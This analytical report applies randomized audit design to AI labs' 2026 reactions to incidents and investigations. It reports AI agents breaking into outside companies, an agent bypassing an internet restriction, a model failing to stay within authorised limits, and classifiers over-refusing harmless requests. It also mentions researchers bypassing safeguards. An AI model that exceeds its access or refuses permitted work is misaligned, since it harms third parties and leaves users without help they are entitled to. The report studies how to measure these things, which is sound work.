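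Mayors also change between audits, so part of the difference could come from new people rather than changed behaviour. When Avis and colleagues looked only at mayors who went through two audits in one term, the reduction was 12.7%. A study of firms would need a similar check for changes of owner or management.

Because the effects of audits can fade, the authority should spread the re-audits over several years. It should re-audit each person only once, since the second audit may change behaviour too.

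### Recording both errors

Examiners should record shortfall and excess separately, because the two can cancel out on a single return.

Examiners also shouldn't know which group a return came from. An examiner who knows about an earlier audit may expect a clean return and search less hard. The authority can remove the old audit papers from the file, assign files to examiners at random and decide in advance which items they check. In Brazil, the comptroller's central office picks the projects at random, and auditors in the field need its approval to look at any others. To test whether the groups have stayed secret, the authority can ask examiners to guess the group after each re-audit. If they are right much more than half the time, something is revealing it.

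To find overcompliance, examiners have to ask about expenses the taxpayer never claimed, and they have little reason to ask if their promotion depends on how much tax they recover.

The authority can measure this weakness by secretly giving examiners test files with known errors. If examiners find only 40% of the planted excess, a true rise of $300 will look like $120. The comparison will still show the right direction of change as long as examiners miss the same proportion in both groups. Repeating a random sample of the re-audits, as the back-checks in Gujarat did, would show whether examiners are actually doing the work.

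### Costs, lost activity and the neighbours

Two people can file equally accurate returns even if one spent $200 on an accountant and the other $2,000, so the authority also needs to ask both groups what compliance cost them.

An audit programme also needs data on lawful activity. A café owner who closes the business after an audit has neither a shortfall nor an excess the following year, so the loss will appear only in sources such as a business register or employment records. For a bank, the equivalent would be the number of customers it turned away or dropped, with enough detail to judge whether it could lawfully have served them.

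The effect on people who were never audited is the hardest to measure. Avis and colleagues found that each additional audited neighbour reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5% if it had a local AM radio station and by 10.4% if it had local television, but found no such effect in places without local media. Some municipalities in their comparison group had therefore also become less corrupt, so the 7.9% estimate understates what the audits achieved.

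The remedy is to draw lots twice, first for towns and then for businesses within them. Suppose the authority audits a fifth of the businesses in some towns and none in others, and finds these average shortfalls afterwards:

- $2,400 in towns without audits
- $2,100 among unaudited businesses in towns with audits
- $1,700 among audited businesses

Comparing audited businesses with unaudited neighbours in the same town gives an effect of $400. The full effect on an audited business is $700, because the neighbours had already reacted by $300. The authority should do the same calculation for excess, since news of an audit can frighten honest neighbours too. This version needs many towns, because a thousand businesses in two towns are little better than two observations if each town has its own boom or recession.

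### Briefing half of the audited group

The steps so far can show that audits increased excess, but not why. People may have chosen a sensible safety margin, or they may have misunderstood the rule or the risk. To find out, the authority can pick a random half of the audited group and, after their audits, tell them what the rule requires and how likely another audit is.

The other half should get a letter of the same length with no useful information in it, because any letter from a tax authority can change what people report. But people also seem to take in the numbers. In a 2010 version of the Danish letter study, Kleven and colleagues found that letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit.

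Suppose the re-audits produce these averages:

| Group | Shortfall | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Unaudited | $2,400 | $150 |
| Audited, not briefed | $1,700 | $450 |
| Audited and briefed | $1,700 | $200 |

The audit increased excess by $300, and the briefing removed $250 of that without increasing the shortfall. Mistaken beliefs therefore caused at least $250 of the new excess. The remaining $50 might be a deliberate safety margin, or a mistake that the briefing failed to correct.

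If the shortfall in the briefed group had instead gone back up to $2,000, mistaken fear had also been keeping some people honest. The authority would have to decide whether $250 less excess was worth $300 more shortfall. It could also increase the number of audits so that the fear was justified.

If a briefing covers both the rule and the odds of an audit, the authority can't tell which of them people had misunderstood. With enough people, it could test four versions: the rule only, the odds only, both, or neither. This matters because a clearer guide to deductions won't help people who understand the rules but expect an audit every year.

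The average can also hide the briefing's effect. Avis and colleagues simulated a policy that gave every municipality information about its neighbours' audits, and it had a modest effect on corruption. Some mayors learned that the risk was higher than they had thought, and others that it was lower. The authority should therefore ask people what risk they expect before it briefs them, and look separately at those who overestimated it. Asking again afterwards would show whether the briefing changed anyone's expectations. If it didn't, a lack of change in excess is not evidence about its cause.

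The same experiment would directly test the lobbying result. Antill and Kalmenovitz only simulated what would happen if the GAO explained to firms and clients what an audit means. If they are right about the firms' fears, firms that get a real briefing should offer audited clients smaller discounts than firms that don't.

### Reading the results

The table gives the most likely reading of each pattern. All changes are relative to the unaudited group, and the first two columns report what the re-audits find.

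| Shortfall | Excess | Other evidence | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Flat | Independent measures improve | Genuine compliance gain |
| Flat | Up | | Overcompliance without a compliance gain; the briefing shows how much of it is overreaction |
| Down | Up | | A genuine compliance gain and new overcompliance together |
| Down | Down | | The audit taught people the rule |
| Up | Down | | People became less careful, perhaps after learning what examiners miss |
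| Flat | Flat | The party's own reports improve, but independent measures don't | Cosmetic compliance |
| Flat or down | Flat | Lawful activity falls | Withdrawal, possibly alongside a genuine compliance gain |

Brazil's results fit any row in which the shortfall can go down, since nobody measured the excess or the loss of lawful activity.

"Flat" has to mean that the study was large enough to notice a change that matters. A small study will find almost everything flat.

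### How many re-audits it takes

The number of re-audits needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the smallest change worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the excess. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size if it is real.

A study needs about 4,360 re-audits in each group to detect a $300 change in excess when the standard deviation is $5,000. The number is large because most people have no excess and a few have a lot, so averages vary widely between samples. With 500 re-audits in each group, the smallest change the study could reliably detect would be almost $900.

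Detecting a $700 change in shortfall would require only about 800 re-audits in each group if the standard deviation were the same. A programme just large enough to detect the compliance gain would therefore usually miss the excess, and the authority might conclude that its audits had no downside.

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many re-audits, so a $150 change would require about 17,440 per group. The briefing experiment adds a third group, which brings the total for a $300 change to about 13,080 re-audits. The IRS could do that many, since it already audits about 15,000 returns a year at random, but a regulator that oversees 251 paper mills could not.

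Smaller regulators can manage with fewer re-audits. If earlier returns predict 40% of the variation in excess, adjusting for them cuts the requirement from 4,360 to about 2,620. Regulators can also count the people with any excess instead of adding up dollars. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% in that share takes about 1,770 re-audits per group, though the result won't show how much money is involved.

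The authority can also sensibly re-audit only a limited share of each group. If it re-audited nearly everyone, it would have to tell people in an honest briefing that another audit was almost certain, and then hardly any caution would be excessive. At a 10% chance of re-audit, 4,360 re-audits require a group of 43,600 people, and everyone in the audited group also needs a first audit. Re-auditing a tenth of the original group each year for five years reduces the required group size to 8,720, but makes the estimate for any single year much less precise.

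### Fewer violations per visit

Auditors who choose cases at random spend most of their time on people who have done little wrong. In Gujarat, inspections targeted by the regulator were estimated to cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. An authority that stopped targeting altogether would miss many serious violators.

It doesn't have to. Suppose 1,000 businesses look risky and 40% of them are breaking the rule, while 9,000 look safe and 5% are. With 200 audits, the authority could expect to find

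- 17 violators if it drew from all 10,000 at random
- 80 if it audited only risky businesses
- 45 if it drew 100 risky businesses and 100 safe ones, by lot within each category.

The mixed draw finds more than half as many violators as pure targeting, and it still allows a fair comparison between audited and unaudited businesses in the same category. Alternatively, the authority can keep its risk-based programme and assign a small number of audits by lottery.

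Random audits can also improve targeting, because an authority that audits only suspects learns little about the violators it doesn't suspect. Whitehouse (2015) reported that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator that inspects the auditors of listed companies, was considering whether to devote some of its inspections to randomly selected audits, partly to learn how widespread deficiencies were.

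### The burden on honest people

An audit takes up an honest person's time and worries them, and gives them little in return. Antill and Kalmenovitz make a similar point about firms. Audits not prompted by suspicion tend to find few failures, but overreaction can be expensive even for a firm that complies with every rule.

Wood and Grose argue that a lottery is at least a fair way to share the burden, since everyone has a similar chance of being picked. The authority can also reduce the burden by checking only a few randomly chosen items on each return, and could pay people for their time. Recording excess also helps, because some people will get money back.

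An audit doesn't necessarily turn people against the auditor. CREW's *How to keep campaigns honest by improving enforcement agencies* reports a survey in which 22% of American state legislators who had experienced a random audit rated their campaign finance agency "very effective", compared with 6% of the others. But agencies that run random audits may be better in other ways, and legislators may think an agency is effective without welcoming its audits.

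### Damage to reputations

A random audit can hurt people in public life, as the Federal Election Commission's audits of House members after the 1976 elections show. Wood and Grose reported on the politics site Good Authority that members whose audits uncovered violations did about 5 percentage points worse at their next election than members who had not been audited.

Members with clean audits seem to have worried too. Audited members, including those with clean results, made on average one more trip home to their districts than unaudited ones. The researchers suspect that members feared voters would not understand that the selection was random. Grose and Wood (2021), in *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators’ Election Outcomes and Behavior*, also found that audited members were more likely to retire. A re-audit would miss anyone who had left office, which is another reason to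 keep everyone in the group they were drawn into.

Wood and Grose recommend public draws like California's, with the selected names posted on the regulator's website. The Federal Election Commission kept its selections secret, but this did not make its audits more accurate, because the audits covered campaigns that were already over.

A public draw is a problem only when the audit covers conduct that people can still change, as with a factory inspection. In that case, the regulator could draw the names in front of witnesses, seal the list and publish it after the visits. Anyone could check that the selection was random, and no factory would know the date of its visit in advance.

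Publicity may not be enough to protect a programme's funding. Some members of Congress complained about the audits and questioned the randomisation at oversight hearings, and Congress then withdrew the money. According to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Transparency and the Federal Election Commission*, the opponents included senior members with violations of their own. A re-audit programme is especially vulnerable to losing its funding partway through because its main results come from the second round. It would be safer to secure the money for both rounds before drawing any names.

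Firms also worry that the results might be used against them in court. Garrett and Mitchell propose requiring firms to report on how they test their compliance programmes, while keeping the test data and those reports out of litigation. They acknowledge that watchdog groups resist such protections, fearing that firms will use them to hide wrongdoing. A narrower rule might be enough for re-audits. The law could protect what a firm reveals about its overcompliance and leave any shortfall open to the usual penalties.

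### When the rule is vague

Examiners can measure overcompliance only if they know what the rule requires. If a law requires "reasonable" checks on customers, two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a bank had to close a particular account.

The assessors can record that disagreement instead of forcing an answer. Suppose several lawyers separately review the accounts that banks closed. For every 1,000 customers at unaudited banks, they agree that 10 closures were unnecessary and disagree about another 10. At audited banks, they agree that 30 were unnecessary and disagree about another 20. The number of unnecessary closures is then between 10 and 20 at unaudited banks and between 30 and 50 at audited ones, so the audits added between 10 and 40.

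When the lawyers disagree about nearly everything, the range will be too wide to be useful. The authority could then issue guidance on the most common disputed cases, as the American banking regulators did for suspicious activity reports, and have the assessors apply it. It should issue the guidance before the first draw, because guidance issued between the first audits and the re-audits will change what both groups do. If the authority still can't say what the rule requires, it can measure what the audits cost, how many customers lost their accounts and whether less crime got through, but not how much of the banks' caution was excess.

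## How AI labs have reacted to incidents and investigations

AI labs took several drastic precautions in 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice paused training and then shelved a new model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, cut off every customer from its newest model three days after releasing it. Only Anthropic's shutdown followed a binding order from an authority. OpenAI acted after its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had exceeded the limits it set. No authority had yet decided whether OpenAI had broken a rule.

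### One binding order and many questions

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict or recall a model in extreme cases.

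So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information in late August. One concerned safety, security and outside testing, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Such requests are binding, and companies can be fined for misleading answers, but they come before any formal proceedings.

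On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about specific incidents. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the labs had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission was still studying the replies to its first requests.

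The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed its most serious incident in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when Keith (2026) reported on the case on October 1 in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

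Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed both labs. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC wants marketing materials as well as documents about incidents and safeguards. The labs could respond with cosmetic compliance, since a company can lower its risk under a law against deception by promising less about its safeguards without changing them.

American states have concentrated on harm to young users. A coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by June (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)). Florida sued the company that month and eight more states sued on October 14, but no court has established the allegations (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)). Oregon sued on November 17 for at least $2.035 billion (Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion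 Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026)). According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, the October complaints also cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management, though not as the main charge.

Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's use of personal data, and OpenAI said it would appeal. By the end of November 2026, no fines had been reported against OpenAI or Anthropic over that year's incidents.

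### Who found the incidents

Most of the incidents became public when the labs announced them, but the labs did not always find them first. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier. In September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

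Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organisations. OpenAI had made its announcement nine days earlier, so Anthropic may have been reacting to another lab's trouble, much as paper mills reacted when neighbouring mills were fined.

A rise or fall in disclosed incidents is hard to interpret. If a lab starts checking old test runs, it will report more incidents even if its models have become better behaved. A lab that fears lawsuits might search less and so report fewer.

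### What the labs did

The table shows the main reactions of 2026. Only the first began with an authority's decision.

| Announced or reported | What came before | Measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | A US export-control order | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| August 18 | The break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until August 28 |
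| August 31 | Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| Late September | An agent got round a restriction on internet access | OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models that involved tools | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| September 28 | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date |
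| November 30 | No specific incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic delayed its next training run and paused general releases of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training run |

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In a letter on June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, as a Reuters story in the Miami Herald reports.

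The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The shutdown was overcompliance because it went beyond the order, but it was not necessarily an overreaction. Without a way to check nationality, and with criminal penalties possible, a lab that judged its risk correctly could have done the same.

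A narrower shutdown might have been possible, because some customers, such as defence contractors, may already know the nationality of every employee who uses the model. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Access by organisation was therefore workable once the department had agreed to it, but two weeks earlier Anthropic would have had to guess whether the department would accept it. Anthropic shut down only the two models named in the order and kept its older ones running.

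Anthropic also had no earlier cases to learn from. The article *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Other agencies did not review the order before it went out, and a Commerce official told Congress that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Axios describes the rules as ad hoc.

The more lasting reaction was a change to Fable 5. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

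By Anthropic's own account, the extra blocking added little safety. The company says that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. If that is right, the classifier seems to have served more to get the model back than to fix a safety problem. Firms in Harrington's model similarly spend extra on compliance to get off the regulator's bad list. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, and the government may have known things it left out of its letter.

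The controls ended on June 30 with conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and the department can reimpose them if Anthropic doesn't (DW). Anthropic therefore still has a reason to be more careful than the risk of misuse alone would justify.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had stopped this training for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

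The pause was proportionate if OpenAI needed those weeks to fix the weaknesses that the Hugging Face incident had exposed. Later events make it hard to argue that it was too long. On September 20, about three weeks after the largest run resumed, an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). This shows that the August repairs were incomplete, although the agent may have exploited a new weakness that nobody could have found in August.

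OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Pausing this much over a fault in one run makes sense as a temporary safety margin when a company doesn't know how many of its other systems share the fault. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and a series of incidents would justify a wider pause than a single fault.

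A temporary margin of caution should shrink as the facts become clearer, whereas an overreaction continues after the company could have learned that its caution was excessive. A dated record of what OpenAI checked, found and restarted would help to distinguish the two. OpenAI has said it will resume when it is confident in its additional safeguards, but outsiders can't measure whether it has met that condition.

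Even with a complete record, nobody could say whether a two-week pause was too long or too short without estimating what it cost, how much it reduced the chance of another serious break-in, and how much damage a break-in would do. Suppose the pause costs a lab $200 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 10% to 4%. It pays for itself if a break-in would cost the lab more than about $3.3 billion. If the chance falls only to 9%, the break-in would have to cost more than $20 billion. Judging whether the pause was good for society also means counting harm to other companies.

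OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). KTVU attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

One way to judge whether OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 is to compare it with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing earlier that month. If GPT-6.1 exceeded its authority more often in the same tests, holding it back was probably proportionate. If the two models did equally well, OpenAI was either too cautious about GPT-6.1 or not cautious enough about Astra.

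The FTC confirmed its investigation two days after the news about GPT-6.1. The inquiry had been under way for months, so OpenAI may have already known about it and acted out of fear of enforcement. But bad test results alone would be reason enough to act.

### Anthropic's halt and its later delay

Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Misconfigured evaluations had let Claude reach real organisations, so halting the evaluations dealt directly with the known problem.

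Pausing the training environments extended the precaution to places where something similar might happen. Whether that was excessive depends partly on what Anthropic found there. If it paused 200 environments and 60 of them had a route to the internet, the pause prevented a lot of trouble. If none did, the pause may still have been sensible at the time, but there was no reason to continue it after the checks.

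Halting an evaluation also harms safety, because the lab learns less about what its model can do. Virkkunen says that the AI Act requires makers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing. A long halt could therefore have reduced one risk while leaving the lab short of what another rule requires.

Anthropic moved the start of training for its latest AI model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The training delay is the hardest response to explain as a repair, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted it. He wanted the company to meet "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of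 its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic's pause may have been a public gesture. The company had listed its shares 11 days earlier and was facing criticism from AI safety advocates. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its share price jumped on the news. On the same day, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each cited their company's voluntary pauses while calling for stricter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). A lab that has already slowed down loses less from a law that makes its competitors do so.

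But a higher share price is weak evidence that the delay was a gesture. Investors could also have thought that it made a costly accident, or another order like the one in June, less likely. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also announced it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei also said that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That could be a large genuine improvement or a set of trivial fixes, since the total doesn't measure severity.

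Anthropic could make the delay easier to judge by publishing the standard it raised. Outsiders would need to know which requirements the company failed in November and whether it will delay again if it still fails them in January. If training starts in January regardless of the test results, it becomes more plausible that the delay was a gesture.

Amodei's statement that there was no incident is also consistent with general deterrence, in which a lab slows down because it expects authorities to be stricter, even when nothing has just gone wrong. By then the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and the Commission had questioned it twice, but the dates alone don't show whether Anthropic slowed down for that reason.

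### How tests measure over-refusal

Labs and independent researchers measure one kind of excessive caution, over-refusal, in which an AI model refuses a request that is harmless and permitted. Nobody routinely measures whether a training pause lasts too long.

A good test pairs harmless requests with harmful ones that look similar. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a program, but a crude filter may react to the word "kill". The harmful counterpart would be a question about how to kill a person. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast. It measures both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones.

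A test of new safeguards needs both harmless and harmful requests. Suppose a lab's old safeguards block 2% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones. If the new safeguards block 6% and 99%, protection has increased, but so has over-refusal. If they block 2% and 99%, they stop more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. If they block 6% and 95%, customers face more refusals with no added safety. A test with only harmless requests could not distinguish the first result from the last.

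Most blocked requests can be harmless even when the safeguards work well. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of its blocks are false alarms. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm the 99 requests would have caused and how much users lost when the other 1,998 were blocked.

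With Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answered the blocked requests, so users lost less than they would have from outright refusals. Researchers also need to test the product customers use, because testing the model without its classifiers will miss the refusals that the classifiers cause.

An unreviewed test on the website seconds0 shows how much the block rate depends on the choice of questions. The test used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight academic subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, answered all 120. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

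The 36% rate depends on which subjects were tested, so it doesn't measure what an ordinary user would experience. It would have been 57% without those last three subjects, and 16% with ten more like philosophy. The samples are also small, and even 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 80%. But the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be due to chance.

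### Did enforcement increase over-refusal?

The biology blocks came before the government's order. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the rest of the model sooner, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic conceded within days of the launch that its safeguards were too stringent, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Anthropic noted in its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users had already complained. Someone who first measured over-refusal in July might have blamed the order for a problem that existed at launch.

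On August 7 Anthropic announced an update that, in its tests, passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. This is evidence against the idea that the order made the lab more cautious about everything, since the lab relaxed these safeguards while the government could still reimpose the controls. However, the biology safeguards had started out so strict that they could hardly have become stricter.

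The 85% figure counts all blocked biology requests, so it doesn't measure over-refusal either. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, of which 900 were harmless, and the new one blocks 150. If the new classifier still catches all 100 requests it should block, harmless blocks fell from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If it catches only 80, harmless blocks fell to 70, but 20 requests that should be blocked now get through. Anthropic says that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no rate, so readers can't tell how much protection was lost, if any.

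The cybersecurity classifier is the only case where a lab has itself linked an increase in over-refusal to a government action. Anthropic trained the classifier in response to the report behind the order and worked on it with the government. The company says the classifier blocks harmless requests more often, but not how much more often.

The lab could measure the change by running the same ordinary coding requests, along with a set of harmful ones, through the old and new classifiers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has tested both versions of the safeguards and could do the same. If the old version blocked 200 out of 10,000 ordinary requests and the new one blocked 350, the change would have added 150 unnecessary blocks. The results on the harmful requests would show how many more of those, if any, the new version blocks.

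This comparison would measure the effect of the new classifier, but not of the order. Anthropic says it updates its classifiers whenever it learns of new ways around them, so it might have trained a similar one after reading Amazon's report even without the order. It would help to compare how many additional harmless requests this update blocked with how many Anthropic's other updates blocked for equally minor bypasses that no government had acted on. If this one blocked many more, government pressure would be a likely reason.

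## How random audits could be used at AI labs

An authority that wanted to test audits on AI labs would have too few labs to work with. Only six companies signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. If the authority audits three of the six, chosen at random, it can't get a statistically significant result, however well the audits work.

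If three of six labs are picked at random for audits, a two-sided permutation test can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. There are 20 ways to pick the three labs. The test calculates the difference between audited and unaudited labs for each one, and the p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Even if all three audited labs improve more than the other three, the opposite pick gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

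With eight labs, four of them audited, the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.03, but only a perfect result would reach it. Repeating the six-lab lottery a year later gives 20 × 20 = 400 combinations and a minimum p-value of 0.005. But the effects of the first audits would have to wear off in between, and tax audits changed what people reported for years. Labs also react to each other's troubles, so auditing three labs would probably affect the other three too.

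### Drawing lots inside a lab

A single lab has plenty of records, and an auditor can draw them at random to learn how common each kind of error is. To learn what an audit changes, the auditor also has to choose at random which parts of the lab to audit. For example, a lab could sort its sensitive requests into 60 topics, and the auditor could audit 30 chosen at random and compare them with the other 30. Even if the topics covered a million requests, the effective sample size would be closer to 60 than to a million, because requests on the same topic tend to pass through the same safeguards and change together.

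The meaning of shortfall and excess depends on the record:

| What the auditor draws | Shortfall | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The run went ahead without a required check or restriction | The run stayed paused after passing every required check |
| Release decision | The lab released a model that had failed or skipped a required test | The lab held back a model that had met every requirement |
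| Incident ticket | Staff closed a reportable incident without reporting it | Staff reported an event that the rule doesn't cover |
| Entry in an access log | A person or AI agent got into a system without authorisation | The system turned away someone with authorisation |
| Request to a model | The model answered a harmful request | The model refused a harmless, permitted one |

A lab makes only a few major release decisions a year, so an auditor can examine all of them, but there are too few for statistical analysis. Requests are so numerous that only the cost of review limits how many an auditor can sample.

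An auditor who sampled only incident tickets would miss every incident for which nobody opened a ticket. The auditor should also sample machine logs and check whether each reportable event has a ticket. Similarly, the list of training runs should come from computer usage records, since a team could leave a run off its own list.

Randomly choosing which of a lab's topics to audit can't reveal a reaction that affects all topics equally. If an audit of 30 topics frightens the lab into retraining the model that answers all 60, refusals rise equally in the audited and unaudited topics. The comparison then shows no effect, because it measures only the additional change in the audited topics. To detect a reaction across the whole lab, the authority would still need to compare labs, for instance by choosing at random when to audit each one.

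### A million requests before and after an investigation

Suppose a lab receives 1,000,000 sensitive requests in the month before an investigation and the same number in a month after it, and refusals rise from 40,000 to 100,000. Outside reviewers read random samples of refused and answered requests without knowing the month or whether the model had refused. They judge that 70% of refused requests and 1% of answered requests were harmful before the investigation, compared with 34% and 0.4% afterwards.

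The model answered 9,600 harmful requests before (1% of 960,000) and 3,600 after (0.4% of 900,000). It refused 12,000 harmless requests before (30% of 40,000) and 66,000 after (66% of 100,000).

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (shortfall) | 9,600 | 3,600 | −6,000 |
| Harmless requests refused (excess) | 12,000 | 66,000 | +54,000 |
| Harmful requests refused | 28,000 | 34,000 | +6,000 |
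| Harmless requests answered | 950,400 | 896,400 | −54,000 |

The lab made a genuine compliance gain but also became much more overcompliant, refusing nine more harmless requests for every harmful answer it avoided. The refusal count alone would show only that refusals rose by 60,000.

These figures are estimates from samples. If reviewers find a share *p* in a sample of *n* from a group of *N* requests, the standard error of the estimated number is

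*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With samples of 2,000 refusals from each month, the standard error of the estimated number of harmless refusals is about 410 before and 1,060 after. The standard error of the change is √(410² + 1,060²), or about 1,140, so the estimated change of 54,000 has a 95% margin of error of about ±2,200.

The fall in harmful answers is much less certain, because reviewers would find only about 20 in the first month's sample of 2,000 answers and 8 in the second's. The margin of error is about 4,900, so the true fall could be anywhere from 1,100 to 10,900. A small audit would therefore measure the downside of the lab's caution precisely and the benefit only roughly, which could make the new safeguards look worse than they are.

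Reading 10,000 answers from each month would cut the margin to about 2,200. Another way is to draw half of the 2,000 answers from the tenth of all answers that the lab's safeguards scored as most suspicious, then weight the results to match the full million. If that tenth contains 90% of the harmful answers, the margin falls to about 2,900 without reading any more answers.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the estimate for the first month rises from 9,600 to about 19,100, but the estimated fall is still close to 6,000 because the error inflates both months' estimates by about the same amount. If they become stricter after the investigation and mislabel 1.5% in the second month, the estimated fall shrinks to about 2,100. Reviewers therefore shouldn't know which month a request came from.

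### What would have happened anyway

The example doesn't show that the investigation caused either change. News of it might have drawn curious people to test the model with harmless questions that sound dangerous, while serious attackers moved to another company's model. The lab may also have planned the stricter safeguards before the investigation began.

A lab can partly remedy this by running the old safeguards on the new requests and recording what they would have done without letting them act, so nobody loses protection. Suppose the old safeguards would have refused 20,000 harmless requests in the second month and let 7,600 harmful ones through. The new safeguards then account for 46,000 of the additional harmless refusals and 4,000 of the harmful answers avoided. The remaining 8,000 refusals and 2,000 avoided answers come from changes in what people asked.

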